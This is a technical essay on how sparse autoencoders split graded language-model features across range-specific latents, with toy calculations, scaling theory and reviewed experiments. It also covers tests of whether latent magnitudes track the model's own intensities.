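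TopK keeps only the latents with the largest pre-activations, so one latent can switch off when another's pre-activation overtakes its own. If a feature lies on a straight ray, dividing its intensity range between two latents this way makes the reconstruction worse. Both latents must output the intensity $g$ to be accurate, but then their pre-activations are equal at every intensity and neither overtakes the other. With pre-activations of $g$ and $2g - 1$, the second latent would overtake the first at $g = 1$, but it would output 5 for an intensity of 3.

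### A line that misses the origin

The situation changes if a feature adds a fixed vector as well as one that grows with its intensity. For example, a price in a text might add one vector that marks it as a price and another that grows with the amount. In two dimensions, let the activation vector be $(1, g)$ whenever the feature is present, with $g$ spread evenly from 0 to 3. These points lie on a straight line that doesn't pass through the origin, so the vector's direction turns by about 72 degrees as $g$ rises from 0 to 3.

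The SAE's decoder offset could absorb the fixed part only if the feature were present on every input. Anthropic's July 2024 notes define intensity as scaling along a ray from the zero point and treat a change of direction as a change of meaning. By that definition, $g$ is not the intensity of one linear feature, but a researcher may still want to measure it.

The best single decoder direction is the leading eigenvector of the average of $xx^\top$, and the smaller eigenvalue is the squared error that remains:

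$$E[xx^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 2 - \sqrt{3.25} \approx 0.197$$

Repeating this separately for $g$ below and above 1 gives errors of 0.066 and 0.063, or 0.064 on average.

| Latents | Active at once | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.197 |
| Two, split at $g = 1$ | 1 | 0.064 |
| Two, for the fixed and graded parts | 2 | 0 |

Whether splitting or graded coding is better therefore depends on the activation budget. A TopK SAE that can activate only one latent for this feature does best with range-specific latents, while one that can activate two can represent $g$ directly. Under an L0 penalty, graded coding has the lower loss when $\lambda$ is below roughly 0.07, because the penalty for a second active latent is then smaller than the error it removes.

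With one place available and encoder rows equal to the decoder directions, the two range-specific latents change over at $g \approx 1.05$. Their magnitudes are:

| $g$ | Single latent | Low-range latent | High-range latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 3.12 | 0 | 3.14 |

The low-range latent rises with the intensity $g$ inside its own range, but its correlation with $g$ over the whole range is −0.78. The single latent has three times the reconstruction error of the split pair, but it measures $g$ better because its value is $0.47 + 0.88g$ at every intensity.

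An L1 penalty encourages splitting even when two latents can be active together. Using one latent for the fixed part and another for the graded part takes a total magnitude of $1 + g$. Latents that point at the two ends of the range, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$, also reconstruct every point exactly, with magnitudes of $1 - g/3$ and $1.05g$. Their total is $1 + 0.72g$, so the L1 penalty favours this solution, in which one latent's magnitude falls as the other's rises. Adding latents between the two would lower the total further, towards the length of the point itself, $\sqrt{1 + g^2}$.

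A ReLU or JumpReLU latent activates on one side of a hyperplane, so if a quantity is represented along a straight line, the latent can't be active only in the middle of that line. If it responds only to intermediate values, either the representation must curve or the latent must also respond to something else that varies with the quantity. A TopK latent can respond only to intermediate values even when the representation is straight, because neighbouring latents with larger activations can push it out of the top k at lower and higher values.

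### Evidence that the budget matters

*A is for Absorption* (2024) found that splitting was more frequent in sparser SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection. This fits the budget argument, though the study looked at yes-or-no properties, such as whether a word starts with a given letter, not graded quantities.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data containing 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, with four active at a time. A manifold here is a curve or surface on which position encodes a value, such as a circle for the days of the week. The SAEs had 512 latents and budgets from 3 to 25. At small budgets, the SAEs split each manifold among latents that also represented unrelated manifolds. At intermediate budgets, a compact group of latents covered each manifold, and at large budgets many redundant latents fired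 for every point.

The score for compact groups peaked at a budget near 4, while patterns of joint activity separated the shapes most cleanly at about 8 to 16. The four shapes need about ten coordinates in total, so the higher range is closer to the budget expected from the offset-line example.

### When tiling takes latents from rare features

Covering a range with many narrow latents is called tiling, and it can use up latents that could represent rarer features. Suppose the offset-line feature occurs on 10 per cent of inputs. Splitting its latent in two lowers the error by 0.133 per occurrence, or an average of 0.0133 per input. Giving the extra latent to an undiscovered feature of intensity 1 would lower the error by 1 per occurrence. If that feature occurs on fewer than 1.3 per cent of inputs, splitting the common feature's latent reduces the average error more.

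Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this trade-off into a scaling theory. Feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ of the SAE's $N$ latents, and training minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on the feature. They assume that frequencies fall with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that each feature's loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$. The best allocation gives feature $i$ a number of latents proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$.

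If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, tiling soon stops paying, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, that number grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only 5.4 times as many features. A single tileable feature can cause this shortfall. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, so about 97 per cent of its latents went to that one feature.

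The theory assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions. They trained SAEs on single toy shapes to see how large $\beta$ might be. On a circle, an L1 SAE's loss kept falling until it had dozens of latents. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05.

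All of those points had length 1. When the length varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a feature's strength varied, adding latents stopped reducing the loss at about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU, and Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument that tiling is harmless in practice.

The half-space rule may explain why tiling stopped, and why the result may not extend to TopK. On a circle of radius 1, a latent that fires when its reading exceeds 0.94 covers about 20 degrees on either side of its direction. At radius 0.5 it never fires, and at radius 2 it covers 62 degrees on either side. A fixed threshold therefore can't cover the same narrow range of angles at every strength. A TopK encoder without offsets can, because scaling the input doesn't change the ranking of its readings, but the toy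 experiments did not include TopK.

Evidence from trained SAEs doesn't settle which case applies. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by firing frequency, measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, and interpreted these as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their formula the slope should be $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put these SAEs in the harmless case. Neither interpretation is reliable, because tiling itself changes how often latents fire.

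They also looked for latents with nearly identical decoder directions, which dense tiling should produce. SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had few such latents. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, but in the one SAE they inspected, the neighbour was always dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters, and may be left over from an attempt at tiling. The result is evidence against very dense tiling but not against coarse splitting, because the two range-specific directions in the offset-line example have a cosine of only 0.80.

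### Range-specific latents in language models

The clearest case comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. In a crosscoder with 10 million latents, the paper found ten that each responded to a particular range of this count. One fired between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two of the ten were active at once, and the ranges widened as the count grew.

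The average activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe predicted the count from the activation vector with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but this doesn't show that the count lies along a single straight direction, because a probe can score well on a curve if one of the curve's coordinates rises fairly steadily. Latents that respond only to middle values are also evidence of a bend, because the crosscoder's encoder works like a ReLU or JumpReLU.

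The model itself represents the count along a curve, so the crosscoder didn't split a straight feature here. Gurnee and colleagues explain that fitting 150 positions along a single ray would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish. The vector's direction therefore encodes the count, and its length within the six dimensions indicates the model's confidence.

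Runaway tiling did not occur here. The later version of the paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), compares dictionaries of three sizes and finds that their count latents cover very similar ranges. Some splitting did occur for another reason. Of three latents active at about 20 to 45 characters, one responded at every line width, one responded more on wide lines, and one fired mainly near the end of the line.

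T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found similar latents in SAEs for open models, with activations that rise to a peak and then fall as line position increases. Automatically generated labels often failed to describe what these latents did, so a search by label could overlook them.

Bhalla and colleagues found overlapping, range-specific latents for several other quantities in Llama 3.1 8B, using L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. For calendar years, some latents followed the decade, while others followed the last digit and fired again every ten years. A high value of a last-digit latent therefore doesn't indicate whether the year is early or late. In every SAE design, the number of latents needed to reconstruct each quantity was well above the number of dimensions it occupied.

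These representations also curve. Bhalla and colleagues list temperature and age as lines, but they seem to mean that the values run between two ends without forming a loop. It is unclear how often SAEs split a quantity that the model represents along a straight line.

Sometimes the network itself divides the range among several neurons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) gives the example of a vision model in which about ten neurons each respond to curves in a particular range of orientations. Range-specific latents for those neurons would accurately describe the model.

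### Detecting a split

If experimenters can vary a quantity, such as a temperature in a sentence, the simplest test for splitting is to plot each latent's average value against it. Gurnee and colleagues found their ten latents this way, looking for smooth curves that changed substantially with the count. A latent whose average value falls while the quantity is still rising is a sign of splitting. *A is for Absorption* tests for split yes-or-no features by training classifiers on a few latents. The same idea works for a graded quantity, which may be split if a regression on several latents predicts it much better than the best single latent does.

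Researchers can tell a straight representation from a curved one by averaging the activation vectors at each value of the quantity and counting the principal components needed to describe the averages. A straight line requires only one, even if it misses the origin. They can then check whether the line, extended to lower values, passes through the average vector for inputs without the feature. If it does, the quantity behaves like an ordinary intensity. A tight budget is a plausible cause of any splitting if the line misses that average, as in the offset-line example.

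Without a known quantity to vary, researchers must group latents by their behaviour. Engels, Michaud and colleagues clustered decoder directions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, then examined the reconstruction from each cluster alone. This can miss latents for distant parts of a range, because their directions may differ widely. Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on colours, days and temperature. Two of them, both based on which latents fire together, recovered the groups, but decoder cosine and the correlation between magnitudes did not. The test used only three latents per quantity.

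One of those measures, the Ising model, describes the on-off pattern of all latents at once:

$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is on and −1 if it is off, $h_i$ accounts for how often it fires, and $J_{ij}$ is the direct link between latents $i$ and $j$ after allowing for the others. This link is positive between latents that jointly represent a quantity and negative between latents that divide its range.

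When latents are rare, a negative correlation between them is weak evidence that they cover different ranges of one intensity. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 1 per cent of tokens should fire together about 100 times in a million tokens, so it is informative if they never do. If each fires on 0.01 per cent, the expected number is 0.01, so finding no cases is uninformative. Latents for alternatives such as "dog" and "cat" may also be mutually exclusive without representing levels of one quantity. Latents for neighbouring ranges of one intensity should overlap or replace each other in a consistent order as the intensity changes.

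### Recombining the latents into one estimate

Adding the magnitudes is correct if the latents share a decoder direction and each is accurate in its own range. In the offset-line example the directions differ, and the sum still ranks inputs correctly but distorts the scale. The sum rises by 0.47 as $g$ goes from 0 to 1, but by 0.91 as $g$ goes from 2 to 3.

With labelled examples, a separate calibration for each latent fixes the scale:

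$$\hat g = \frac{m_{\text{low}} - 0.88}{0.47} \quad \text{or} \quad \hat g = \frac{m_{\text{high}} - 0.42}{0.91}$$

depending on which latent is active. Both formulas are exact up to rounding, but the first more than doubles any error in the magnitude, so the estimate is less reliable at low intensities.

When overlapping latents lie on a curve, the average of their preferred values, weighted by their magnitudes, gives a rough estimate of the underlying value. If the latents centred on 45 and 55 characters are equally active, the estimate is 50, and if the first is three times as active, it is 47.5. Shrinking all the magnitudes by the same factor doesn't change this average, but subtracting a constant from them can. Periodic latents, such as those for the last digit of a year, require a model of the whole pattern instead.

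Another approach uses the group only to find the relevant subspace, then projects the activation vector onto it. In the example, the two range-specific directions span the whole plane, so the projection recovers $(1, g)$ exactly. For days and colours in Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that this projection preserved the continuous structure better than either the latent magnitudes or the group's partial reconstruction. When the feature's values lie along a curve, the estimate is the value at the point on the curve nearest the projection.

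The projection brings back the interference that the latents' thresholds had removed. Subtracting the reconstruction from latents outside the group should remove much of it, if those latents' magnitudes are accurate. The model's own precision also limits accuracy. Probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained directly on Haiku's activations still had a typical error of about 5 characters.

Estimates from whole groups of latents may also be easier to compare between SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual latents matched poorly across designs, but that their joint responses to a given quantity were highly consistent.

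*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) avoids regrouping by training with blocks of directions from the start. The sparsity rule selects whole blocks, so the fixed and graded parts of the offset-line feature could share one selection, and the sparsity budget would not favor splitting them. In vision models, the concepts the method recovered typically had two to four dimensions.

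## Whether latent values track the language model's own intensities

Even when one latent covers a feature's whole range, its value may not match how strongly the language model represents the feature. Researchers don't know the true intensities, so they can compare the latent's value with a graded property of the text, a direction fitted to ratings of that property, or the change in the model's output when they alter the value.

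### What each substitute can show

In a graded-input test, the texts differ in how much of a property they have. For example, "fine", "good" and "superb" differ in sentiment, "possibly" and "certainly" in certainty, and "a few" and "hundreds" in quantity. The latent passes if its value rises with the text's rating for that property.

Comparing a latent's values with human ratings tests their order but not their scale, because the model may represent ratings of 1, 2 and 3 with intensities of, say, 1, 4 and 9. The comparison therefore can't detect shrinkage that preserves the order. If the latent ranks examples differently from people, the autoencoder may be inaccurate, or the model itself may not grade the property as people do.

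A regression direction is the vector $v$ for which $v \cdot x + c$ best predicts the ratings from the activation vector $x$. If it predicts ratings of new texts much better than the latent does, the activation vector contains graded information that the latent misses. But the regression can use anything in $x$ that correlates with the ratings, whether or not the model uses it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two entries of the activation vector are always equal and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first entry gives a slope of 1, even though changing that entry alone doesn't change the output.

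A dose-response test changes the latent's value from $a$ to a chosen value $a^*$ and measures the output:

$$x' = x + (a^* - a)\,w$$

where $w$ is the latent's decoder direction. The test stays within the natural range if the latent also takes the value $a^*$ on ordinary text. Unlike the other two, it shows how later layers respond. However, it tests the decoder direction and not the encoder's estimate. If every value of a latent were 20 per cent too low, the output would still respond in the same way to each unit the experimenter added.

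### Human ratings

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, compared SAE latents with human ratings of valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how calm or agitated) for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. They recorded the latents' values for each word in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, using six SAEs per model. They then trained a predictor made of many small decision trees and tested it on words held out of training.

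The latents predicted both valence and arousal ratings, but predicted valence better. Predictors trained on one language also worked on the other, though less accurately. Latents associated with emotion words in both languages did about as well as all the latents, while those associated with them in neither language did significantly worse. The correlations appear only in bar charts.

This is good evidence that the latents jointly contain information about emotional tone, but weak evidence that any one latent's value tracks intensity correctly. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, the English emotion set alone contained 8,249. A decision tree can also split on whether a latent is active, so the predictor could distinguish "content" from "ecstatic" by which latents fire. Replacing every non-zero value with 1 and retraining the predictor would show how much the values add. Wu and colleagues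 don't report this comparison.

Comparable tests for certainty are hard to find. The closest case for quantity is the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where each latent covered only part of the range.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that many interpretable latents often failed to fire on new texts generated to resemble those that activate them. The problem got worse on average as SAEs got wider. These failures are another obstacle because in a graded-input test they would look like an intensity of zero. The study leaves activation strength to future work. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses latents to measure concepts in text for statistical analysis, leaves magnitudes out of its default method because researchers don't yet understand them well.

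### Regression directions and the model's output

Direct comparisons between a single latent and a regression on the same graded ratings also seem scarce. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) makes a related comparison for the presence of a concept, testing pretrained SAEs against single directions built for concepts chosen in advance, on 15 tasks and ten language models. Directions based on the difference in activations between examples with and without the concept were best at detecting it, while directions based on gradients were best at changing the model's behaviour. A direction that measures a property well may therefore reveal little about how the model uses it.

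Guo and colleagues measured how far the two can differ on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital or simple addition, using one SAE for each of four models: GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B. Within groups of prompts that shared a task, answer and length, they regressed the log-probability of the answer on the projection of the last token's activation vector onto a latent's decoder direction. They then used gradients to calculate how much moving the activation vector along that direction would change the output.

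For latents selected by a standard importance test, the median effect of a one-unit change was only 2.8 to 4.6 per cent of the regression slope. The groups had at most eleven prompts, so individual slopes are noisy, but the paper's checks for sampling noise also support the conclusion that the slopes overstate the effect. When a latent's projection is higher on one prompt than another, much else in the activation vector differs too, so a strong correlation with the output is poor evidence of how much the latent's value contributes to it.

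### Changing a latent within its natural range

Wieciech and colleagues ran a dose-response test on 146 of their signed gated latents. They set each latent to seven values, from near the bottom of its usual negative range to near the top of its usual positive range, in 12 contexts where it was active. The effect on the output mostly moved in one direction as the value rose. The average Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the effects are in the same order as the values, was between 0.75 and 0.99 depending on the model and site. With seven values, a tau of 0.75 means that about 18 of the 21 pairs are in the right order.

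Kendall's tau shows that larger values have larger effects, but not whether doubling the value doubles the effect. Guo and colleagues came closer to testing this. For small steps, the measured effect matched the one predicted from the gradient almost exactly. For steps scaled to the latent's highest observed value, the prediction still had the right sign for nearly all latents. At five times that size, the prediction was off by more than half for most latents.

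These results fit a roughly proportional response within the natural range, but they don't prove it, because the measured effect averages a step up and a step down, which hides some curvature. If raising a latent adds 3 to the output and lowering it by the same amount removes only 1, the average effect is 2 per step, the same as for a straight line that changes by 2 in each direction.

Effects are also hard to compare between prompts. Let $z$ be the latent's value on a prompt and $\Gamma$ the rate at which the output changes along its decoder direction. If the latent is active at one token, setting it to zero changes the output by about $-z\Gamma$. The average over prompts is

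$$-E[z\Gamma] = -E[z]\,E[\Gamma] - \mathrm{cov}(z, \Gamma)$$

Suppose a latent has a value of 4 on a prompt where the model's sensitivity, $\Gamma$, is 0.1, and a value of 1 on another where $\Gamma$ is 0.5. Removing the latent changes the output by −0.4 on the first prompt and −0.5 on the second. The stronger activation has the smaller effect, even if both values are exactly right. The size of an effect therefore can't measure intensity unless it is corrected for the model's sensitivity on each prompt. Guo and colleagues found that the covariance term was larger than the other term for a substantial share of the latents they selected.

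In TopK SAEs, the average effect of removing a latent also depends on how many latents can be active. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tested latents for single tokens at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. Removing one lowered the relevant output score by an average of 0.152 in a TopK SAE with $k = 25$, but by only 0.036 with $k = 100$. This may be because each TopK latent accounts for more of the activation vector when fewer can be active. The trend is clear in the averages but very weak across individual latents, with a rank correlation of 0.077. In JumpReLU SAEs, the drop stayed near 0.04 for L0 values from 14 to 95. The experiment varied the number of active latents but not the value of the latent being removed, so it doesn't test how the effect changes with that value.

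Many steering experiments vary the steering strength without relating it to the range of values the latents naturally take. Wu and colleagues asked two models to write a sentence for each of 400 neutral words while adding an emotion vector at strengths from 0 to 20. A classifier's score for the intended emotion rose steadily with strength. But the vectors combined many latents (45 for fear), and the score measures the classifier's confidence more than the intensity of the emotion. According to *ScopeSAE*, side effects overwhelm the intended effect at high enough strengths.

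### Latents that are only on or off

If a latent's strength carries useful information, removing that information should make an SAE perform worse. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* by forcing every latent to be 0 or 1. Their encoder applies TopK and then replaces each positive value with 1, so an active latent always writes the same vector, however strong its pre-activation was. They use a substitute gradient for this replacement step, as in JumpReLU training.

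Binary latents can represent a graded feature only in combination. Suppose a feature's intensity is spread evenly between 1 and 3. A single binary latent does best by always writing an intensity of 2, which leaves an average squared error of 0.33, or 8 per cent of the feature's average squared length. Four binary latents along the same direction, switching on at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, reduce the error to 0.02. At high intensities, however, all four are active and use four places in the activation budget instead of one.

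Quirke and colleagues ran most of their experiments on skip-transcoders, which are transcoders with a linear path added from the MLP block's input to its output. They trained these for SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, with budgets from 16 to 128 and three random seeds. The language model's prediction loss increased more when the binary version replaced the original MLP output than when the continuous version did. The linear path remains continuous in both versions, so some graded information can bypass the binary latents. The test may therefore understate how much it matters to lose the latents' strength.

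Interpretability was measured by having a language model write an explanation of each latent from 40 examples spread over its range of activation, then use the explanation to classify new examples. In the "detection" test, the model judged whether a passage activated the latent, and in the "fuzzing" test, whether a highlighted token did. On fuzzing, binary latents matched or beat continuous ones at every layer and budget when each latent counted equally.

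Weighting latents by how often they fired changed the result, and continuous latents then scored slightly better than binary ones. At one layer, the most frequent binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10 per cent. These very frequent latents tended to be hard to interpret, and a few of them can greatly lower a weighted average. For example, if 99 latents score 0.9 and each fires on 0.1 per cent of tokens, while one scores 0.5 and fires on half of them, the plain average is 0.90 but the weighted average is 0.57.

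This reversal did not occur in a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, where binary latents had higher F1 scores on every measure:

| Test | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, latents weighted equally | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, latents weighted equally | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

The larger model had only one training run, so it is unclear whether the reversal depends on model size. The scores may also be too high for both versions, because the inactive examples were random text. A binary latent for the verb "search" had a perfect score, yet it did not fire on some uses of the word.

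After fine-tuning, classifiers that used a few binary latents were more accurate than those that used continuous ones at three of the four layers tested, for example 67.8 per cent against 60.4 per cent at layer 9. At the first layer they were less accurate, at 64.0 per cent against 69.1 per cent. Such classification tasks mostly require detecting whether a concept is present, so they depend less on its strength.

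### Needed information or hidden information

The higher prediction loss suggests that graded values carry information the language model uses, but some of the extra loss could come from other effects of binarisation. It gives a false firing just above the cut-off the same weight as a strong, correct one. Binary latents are also harder to train. Nearly all the latents in the binary SAEs went unused with the standard optimiser, so Quirke and colleagues switched to another.

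One concern is that continuous values hide information that nobody can interpret. One continuous latent fired inside the documentation strings of Python code when its value was in the top 70% of its range, but lower values occurred in many unrelated contexts. An explanation based on strong activations would miss whatever the weak ones contribute.

Weak activations can carry useful information and still be hard to interpret. Quirke and colleagues suggest that training moved this information into the very frequent binary latents. If so, it was useful enough to keep but no easier to interpret there. They suspect that some mixing of unrelated meanings is unavoidable. They don't recommend binary latents for most purposes, and propose combining them with continuous latents in future designs.

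Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested another binary design in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, penalising the entropy of each latent across a batch and correlations between latents. They report no very frequent latents, and more interpretable latents than any method they compared. The frequent latents in Quirke and colleagues' experiments may therefore result partly from TopK training and not from binarisation alone.

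However, Cho and colleagues had to bring back a form of magnitude. They scale a latent's activation by how informative its firing is, to find the tokens on which the latent matters most. They also offer a decoder that combines several binary units into one real number, which reduces the information lost.

A compromise is to round the values. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) stores each non-zero value in 7 bits, enough for 128 levels. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, it takes 15 bits to specify which latent is active, so the value would make up about a third of the description of each active latent. This share doesn't show how much of the information in the value the language model uses.

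### Explaining a latent's strength

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, argue that even if a latent fires exactly when a concept is present, a full explanation must also account for how strongly it fires, or show that the strength doesn't matter. The strength doesn't matter only if any two values with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable. For example, if a unit above some level is supposed to mean "this variable holds a string", then swapping one typical value above that level for another should not affect performance.

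They applied this idea to small language models trained on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, they removed every unit the model didn't need. They then restricted each remaining unit to two values and measured the loss on the task. The two values and the cut-off between them were adjustable. During training, they gradually turned each unit's continuous response into a step.

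Many tasks still worked, although the results were noisy. Larger models with the same number of non-zero weights tended to tolerate the restriction better. Models of the same size with more non-zero weights also tended to tolerate it better, although their circuits were larger and in that sense harder to interpret.

This is evidence only that strength is irrelevant to some tasks. Every task was a choice between two continuations, for which on-off signals may be enough. The units were also the model's own neurons and channels rather than SAE latents.

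Some units couldn't be reduced to two values but were still understandable. The values of certain attention channels grew steadily through the text, which made the model attend more to recent tokens. Another unit had three values: one for text outside a list, one for text inside a list, and one for text inside a nested list.

The model's method for tracking these nested lists is an example of how strength can be explained. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one channel. A later head compares this value with a threshold, which determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. If each opening bracket contributes 1 and every other token 0, the value after ten tokens is 0.1 for a simple list and 0.2 for a nested one. After 40 tokens, the nested list's value has fallen to 0.05, below the simple list's value at ten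 tokens.

Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. A graded-input test that varied only the nesting depth would have shown a perfect relationship with depth and missed the dependence on length.

Researchers know how this channel gets its value, so they could also use it as a known intensity for testing SAEs on a trained language model. They could train an SAE on the layer that contains the channel, find the latent that best matches it, and compare the latent's value with the channel's at each token.
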